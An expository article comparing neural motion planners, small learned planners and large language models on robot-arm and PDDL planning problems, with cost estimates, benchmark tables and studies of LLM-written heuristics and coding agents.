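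The minimum score of 4 compresses these differences and can hide serious failures. A planner that matched a path rated 8 in 95% of scenes and turned the wrong way in the other 5% would average 7.8, higher than all but one of these entries. The test also stops after one prediction, before the planner faces the consequences of its own path, so it cannot measure compounding errors, the main weakness of imitation learning.

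### Copying a slow planner for a robot arm

A robot arm has to reach its target without any part of it touching an obstacle. Its joint angles form a *configuration*, which fixes the position of the whole arm. A plan is a sequence of configurations that avoids collisions. An arm with seven joints and 100 possible angles for each has 100 trillion configurations, and no simple formula separates the safe ones from the rest.

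Conventional planners avoid this problem in two ways. *Sampling-based* planners try random configurations, discard those in collision and link the others into a network of safe movements until it connects the start to the goal. They have strong guarantees but can be slow. *Optimisation-based* planners start with a rough path and adjust it to reduce a penalty for collisions, length and jerky movement.

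A neural motion planner learns to imitate the results. Motion Policy Networks and Neural MP are two examples, and the general method works like this:

1. A program generates many simulated scenes with different obstacles, starts and goals.
2. A slow conventional planner solves them.
3. A network learns to predict the next small change in the joint angles from the current angles, the goal and a description of the obstacles, often a cloud of points such as a depth camera produces.
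4. To plan a new movement, the network predicts one step, takes the result as its new position and repeats until it reaches the goal.

Errors can compound in the fourth step, as they do in driving. But most arms work among objects that stay still, so a program can check the complete path for collisions and call a conventional planner if the check fails. Suppose the network takes 0.1 seconds and the conventional planner takes 5 seconds. If the network succeeds 90% of the time in familiar clutter, the average planning time is 0.6 seconds. If it succeeds only 40% of the time in unfamiliar clutter, the average rises to 3.1 seconds. These failures waste time but cause no collisions, provided the program knows where the obstacles are. A car in traffic can't take several seconds to replan, because other road users keep moving.

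### Familiar and unfamiliar clutter

Neural planners handle new goals better than new obstacle arrangements. In *RoboArm-NMP*, Jurgenson, Sudry and colleagues (2024) compared several designs in simulation. The best ones mostly succeeded when only the goal was new but had difficulty when the obstacles were rearranged.

Soleymanzadeh, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2026) describe the same weakness in their review of the field, *Toward Generalist Neural Motion Planners for Robotic Manipulators*. They trace it partly to the problem itself, because a small change in the scene can completely change the correct plan. For example, an arm 10 centimetres thick can pass through a 12-centimetre gap between two shelves, but if someone lowers the upper shelf by three centimetres, the gap is too narrow and the arm has to go all the way around. A network that has learned to treat similar scenes alike will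 steer into the shelf.

More varied training may help. The 2025 thesis *Unlocking Generalization for Robotics via Modularity and Scale* tests Neural MP on a real arm in four settings absent from its training: industrial bins, a shelf, cubbies with drawers and doors, and a shelf the arm had to navigate while holding an object. According to the thesis, Neural MP performs well in tight spaces, where sampling-based planners struggle because few random configurations fall inside a narrow gap.

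How much time a network saves depends on the planner it replaces. The thesis compares Neural MP with AIT\*, a sampling-based planner, and with cuRobo, which optimises many paths at once on a graphics processor and is orders of magnitude faster than AIT\*. A network that is far faster than AIT\* may therefore save little or no time compared with cuRobo.

Soleymanzadeh and colleagues also point to a shortage of data. Language models could learn from text on the internet, but no comparable source exists for arm movements, and most neural planners were trained on small datasets made for one kind of problem. Larger networks might capture more of what planning problems have in common, but they also take longer to run, and speed is the main reason to use a network instead of a conventional planner.

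## Small planners and large language models compared

A small planner needs training on its domain before it can solve any problems, but then uses very little compute on each one. A large language model can attempt a planning problem directly from a written description, but each attempt takes a lot of compute. In a 2026 test on competition problems, the best language model solved about as many as the best classical planners. It also solved somewhat more than a specialised graph network did on similar problems. Programs written by language models have since performed about as well, and they run on an ordinary processor.

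### Four kinds of cost

A model's parameter count determines how much memory it needs. The Sokoban network DRC(3,3) has 1.29 million parameters, which fit into about five megabytes. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports that DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion parameters, needs over 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. But parameter count is a poor guide to how much computation each answer takes. The Tiny Recursive Model has only a few million parameters but reuses them hundreds of times, while DeepSeek R1 uses only part of its network for each token.

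Both small planners and large language models need training before use. Aichmüller and colleagues trained their graph network for 12 hours per domain. Training a language model costs far more, but developers spread that cost over all its users through the price per token.

The small network isn't always as much faster per problem as its size suggests. The graph network took 3.8 seconds on average to solve a ten-by-ten Sokoban level greedily, and 22 seconds with search. A language model that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning takes over three minutes, assuming 100 tokens a second.

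Energy use per problem is the hardest resource requirement to establish. Corrêa and colleagues say that language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time than classical planners, which run on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory and typically finish within seconds. They did not measure energy use, but the difference in hardware makes the claim plausible.

### When a small planner pays for itself

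A user with only a few problems should probably pay for the language model, and a user with very many should train a small planner. The break-even number of problems is

*N = training cost ÷ (large-model cost per problem − small-planner cost per problem)*

Suppose a language model writes 20,000 tokens per problem at $20 per million tokens, or $0.40 per problem, and the small planner costs $0.001 per problem. The hourly rate and the staff cost in the table are also assumptions. The $17.30 is the average cost that *LeanPlan* reports for having a language model write a heuristic for one domain and prove it correct.

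| Up-front cost | Amount | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Language model writes a heuristic with a proof | $17.30 | 44 problems |
| 12 hours of training at $2 an hour | $24 | 61 problems |
| The same training plus $10,000 of staff time | $10,024 | about 25,000 problems |

Staff time matters far more than computing here. A network that works at the first attempt takes only an afternoon to recoup the work put into it, but one that needs weeks of adjustment may never do so.

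The same formula gives a different break-even point for energy, again using assumed figures. If training draws 500 watts for 12 hours, it uses 6,000 watt-hours. If the language model then uses 10 watt-hours per problem and the small planner uses 1.4, the break-even point is about 700 problems.

The formula also holds only if the small planner solves every problem the large model would. If it solves only a share *q*, the user can check each plan and send the failures to the large model. The average saving per problem is then *q* times the large model's cost, minus the small planner's cost. With *q* at 60%, the $24 network breaks even after 101 problems instead of 61.

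### Language models on competition problems

Corrêa and colleagues generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. They used the competition's size ranges, so the Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks. Each language model received the rules and the problem in PDDL, plus a worked example from each of two other domains. It had one attempt and no tools, and a validation program checked the plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes per problem.

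The researchers also ran every problem with scrambled names. An action such as "unstack b3 b2" might become "qzv w17 k02", with each name replaced the same way throughout. The logic of the problem stays the same, so scrambling makes no difference to a classical planner, but a language model can no longer use what it knows about blocks and towers.

| System | Ordinary names | Scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
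| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Language models improved very quickly, from GPT-3.5, which solved no problems, to GPT-5, which matched LAMA. GPT-5 also found a valid 1,729-step plan for a lift problem. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 11 more of the 360 problems than Scorpion Maidu. The three classical planners also have different strengths. Adding up the best score among them in each domain gives 253 solved problems, so running all three on every problem would solve at least that many without a graphics processor.

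Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems when the names were scrambled, although it wrote many more reasoning tokens, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536. Its reasoning text shows that it regularly recognised four of the domains. In Sokoban, for example, it worked out from the rules that it was pushing boxes around a grid. It never recognised the other four. If its success depended on remembering familiar domains, it should have lost many more problems in those four, but the net loss was seven in each group. This is fairly good evidence that the model can plan from unfamiliar symbols, though it may still have learned general methods from similar problems in training.

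### Gemini and the graph network side by side

Aichmüller and colleagues tested their network on the competition's original problems, so the two sets differ, although the problem sizes come from the same ranges. LAMA ran on both sets, so its results give a rough check on whether they are equally hard.

| Domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Graph network, greedy | Graph network, with search | LAMA, new problems | LAMA, original problems |
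|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 76% | 100% | 79% | 62% | 61% |
| Childsnack | 98% | 41% | 29% | 40% | 40% |
| Floortile | 56% | 20% | 28% | 22% | 13% |
| Miconic | 80% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Rovers | 36% | 24% | 11% | 76% | 79% |
| Sokoban | 33% | 14% | 32% | 47% | 44% |
| Spanner | 100% | 100% | 27% | 33% | 33% |
| Transport | 67% | 73% | 57% | 73% | 77% |
| Average | 68% | 59% | 45% | 57% | 56% |

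LAMA's two averages are almost the same, so the comparison seems reasonable except perhaps in Floortile. Gemini is nine points ahead of the greedy network on average, but the network is better at Blocksworld and Miconic, where a simple policy solves every problem. Gemini is far better at Childsnack, where the network has to score millions of possible actions in the largest problems. Neither does well in Rovers or Sokoban, and LAMA beats both there.

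The researchers trained a separate network for each domain and kept the best of five training runs, while Gemini had no training on these particular problems and no second attempt. For a company with a new kind of planning problem and no machine-learning staff, this difference in preparation could matter more than nine points of coverage.

### Later tests and shortest plans

Those problems accept any valid plan. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested whether Gemini 3 Pro finds the shortest one. In their main Blocksworld problems, each tower contains at most one block that the goal mentions. The planner has to uncover these goal blocks and stack them, so the minimum number of actions follows from a formula:

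*2 × (number of blocks covering the goal blocks) + 2 × (number of goal blocks − 1)*

With three goal blocks and ten blocks on top of them, the shortest plan takes 2 × 10 + 2 × 2 = 24 actions.

LAMA ran into difficulty at around 25 goal blocks, while Gemini solved some problems with over 100. The paper says that Gemini's plans are optimal whenever it succeeds, but this is inconsistent with the paper's figures. On the problems with growing numbers of goal blocks, Gemini reportedly solved about 58%, and 21% optimally, so only about a third of its valid plans were the shortest possible. The problems also suit a language model unusually well, because a simple rule solves all of them, whereas a general search program has to deal with a huge number of irrelevant moves.

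Other models did much worse on easier problems. PlanBench is an older collection whose Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports scores of 6.2% for GPT-5.2 and 60.5% for Claude 4.6 on what appear to be 600 PlanBench problems with scrambled names. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports 33% for GPT-5.4 and 97% for Gemini 3 Flash on a sample of the same kind.

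GPT-5.4 is unlikely to be this much worse at planning than GPT-5, which solved 12 of 45 scrambled Blocksworld problems that were mostly far larger. The gap may come from a difference in reasoning effort, since GPT-5.5 did far worse on mazes when it answered without reasoning first. A language model's planning score is therefore hard to interpret unless the amount of reasoning is also reported.

### Counting squares in a corridor

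*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on a trivial version of Sokoban. The player, one box and the target were in a straight corridor, and the player only had to keep pushing the box in the same direction. The corridors were 5 to 100 squares long, in four orientations. Accuracy dropped steeply once a solution needed more than about 25 to 30 moves.

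The Sokoban network had trouble with long corridors because its path signals faded, whereas the language models seem to lose count of the squares. If a model miscounts with probability *p* at each square, it gets through a corridor of length *ℓ* with probability (1 − *p*)^*ℓ*. When *p* is 2%, the probability of success is 60% for 25 squares, 36% for 50 and 13% for 100. GPT-5-mini averaged about 13% on corridors of 90 to 100 squares, but it did unexpectedly well at around 50, which the formula does not explain.

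Monti and colleagues then let GPT-5-mini describe the corridor in PDDL and call a classical planner, which helped only modestly. The model made seven syntax errors in 320 trials, so the planner usually ran. However, the model often gave the corridor the wrong length, and the resulting plans did not solve the original problem.

The researchers suggested that the models have a fundamental limit on forward planning. La Malfa and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper, using only corridors of 90 to 100 squares. In their system, a language model writes the PDDL, a validation program reports errors, and further calls to the model fix them before a planner runs.

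| Model | Alone | With planning tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | about 13% | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 34% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76% | 68% |

The Gemini scores rule out a general limit of 25 or 30 moves for language models. Tools can also lower performance, as they did for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could usually solve the corridor directly but probably made mistakes when translating it into PDDL. By contrast, the same system raised GPT-5.4 from 33% to 100% on PlanBench's scrambled Blocksworld, where the problem already consists of explicit facts and the model has nothing to count. A language model graded the PlanBench answers, and its scores for the same set of answers could vary by several points, far too little to explain this increase.

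### The cost of a chess move

Chessformer, the network from the chess section, chooses a move in a single run that takes about 7.6 billion operations. A language model uses roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion active parameters, an assumed size, would use 200 billion operations per token, enough for about 26 Chessformer moves. If it reasoned for 5,000 tokens before moving, it would use enough operations for about 130,000 Chessformer moves.

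The specialised networks are fundamentally the same kind of machine as large language models. Chessformer is a transformer, as are most language models, but it was trained only on chess. It can't explain a move or play any other game.

Playing strength is harder to compare because a language model's results depend on whether its prompt lists the legal moves and on what happens after an illegal move. The comparison hardly matters to someone who just wants good moves, since a language model that can run programs can call Stockfish.

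### Language models that write heuristics

A language model can also write the planner as a program that solves problems without further calls to the model. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025), language models wrote heuristics in Python for the 2023 competition domains. A search program using these heuristics solved more problems than one using the classical FF heuristic, even when FF was written in a much faster programming language.

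That method generated 25 candidates per domain and kept the one that solved the most training problems. Testing them took about 206 processor-hours per domain. A score indicates that a candidate is bad but not why. *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp, 2026) replaces the score with a requirement that the heuristic be *direct*, meaning that hill climbing, which always moves to a state with a lower value, can never get stuck on the way to the goal. A checker looks for a state that violates this requirement and passes it to the language model, which then writes a new version of the heuristic.

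In one Blocksworld example, b1 is on b2 and b3 is on b4, and the goal is to swap b1 and b3. The first heuristic counted two actions for each misplaced block, giving a value of 4. After the arm lifts b3, the heuristic accounts for b1 being in the way, and the value rises to 5. Lifting b1 has the same effect, so every available move raises the value and hill climbing stops. The repaired heuristic adds 2 from the start because the two blocks obstruct each other, giving a value of 6, which is the length of the shortest plan. Lifting a block now lowers the value to 5.

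The method needed an average of 3.4 candidates and under 11 minutes of testing per domain. Using hill climbing alone, its programs solved 623 of the competition's 900 test problems, while the older method solved 573 with search and the same language model. When the researchers gave the model only coverage scores as feedback, the programs solved 412 with hill climbing.

The programs and the graph network were tested on the same problems, so this comparison is closer than the one with Gemini. The programs solved 69% and the greedy network 62%. The programs did better in Childsnack (80% against 41%), Rovers (47% against 24%) and Sokoban (33% against 14%), and worse in Blocksworld (86% against 100%) and Spanner (83% against 100%). They also had only five minutes per problem, while the network had up to an hour. In 2,700 test runs, only one program got stuck because its heuristic broke the rule.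 All the other failures were timeouts, so faster code would probably raise the score.

### Heuristics with proofs

Corrêa and colleagues wrote that classical planners still had a decisive advantage at finding shortest plans. *LeanPlan* narrows that claim. Its heuristics come with computer-checked proofs that they never overestimate the distance to the goal.

The heuristic for Miconic, the lift domain, shows how simple such a program can be. It counts two actions for each waiting passenger (boarding and leaving), one for each passenger in the lift, and one for each floor where the lift still has to stop. Suppose the lift is on floor 1 with one passenger going to floor 5, and two people are waiting on floor 2, one going to floor 5 and the other to floor 7. The value is 2 × 2 + 1 + 3 = 8. The shortest plan also takes eight actions, since the lift can move between any two floors in one action.

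With five minutes per problem, LeanPlan found shortest plans for 281 of the 900 test problems, compared with 221 for Scorpion, a leading classical planner for this task. Much of the lead came from one domain, Spanner, without which the totals were 209 and 191. The researchers also invented three domains that could not have been in the language model's public training data. LeanPlan solved 67 of the 270 problems in these domains, and Scorpion solved 51. LeanPlan still uses a classical search method, so the results are better evidence for combining learned and classical methods than for replacing one with the other.

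### Coding agents for robot planning

Robot problems are harder to put into a program because a plan also has to account for shapes, reach and friction. Merler, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems*, gave coding agents a description of each task, access to a simulator, and a budget of $20. The agents could run their own experiments before submitting a program. The researchers then froze the program and tested it on 100 new instances, with no language model involved. They did this five times for each of 28 simulated environments.

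Hand-engineered planners were available for 16 of the environments and solved 47% of the instances on average. Programs from GPT-6 Astra solved 95%, those from Claude Opus 5 solved 82%, and those from GPT-5.6 Sol solved 56%. In the environments where the number of objects varies, the hand-engineered planners took 29 seconds of computing time per instance, compared with 2.1 seconds for the Opus programs and 0.5 seconds for the Astra programs.

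Being able to experiment seems to be essential. An older method had the same budget and could read the simulator's source code, but its language model could not run tests of its own choosing. With Opus 5, the older method averaged 28% over all 28 environments, while the Opus agent scored 74% without the source code and 84% with it. In one run, the agent moved a simulated arm that was holding a cube and used the cube's position to correct its model of the arm, reducing the typical error from 39 millimetres to 2.

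Results varied between runs. On a task that involves putting cubes on a shelf, some Opus programs solved every instance and others none, so a user may have to generate and test several programs before relying on one. The agents also did poorly at sweeping and pouring many small objects. All the environments gave them exact object positions, which a real robot would have to get from its sensors.

Some programs failed to generalise, much as trained networks do. In a sorting task, Astra's programs inferred which bin each cube belonged in from the order in which the simulator listed them. That rule worked with four cubes but failed in every instance with twenty. When the agent could read the source code, its programs looked up each cube's actual bin, and their average score rose from 43% to 95%.
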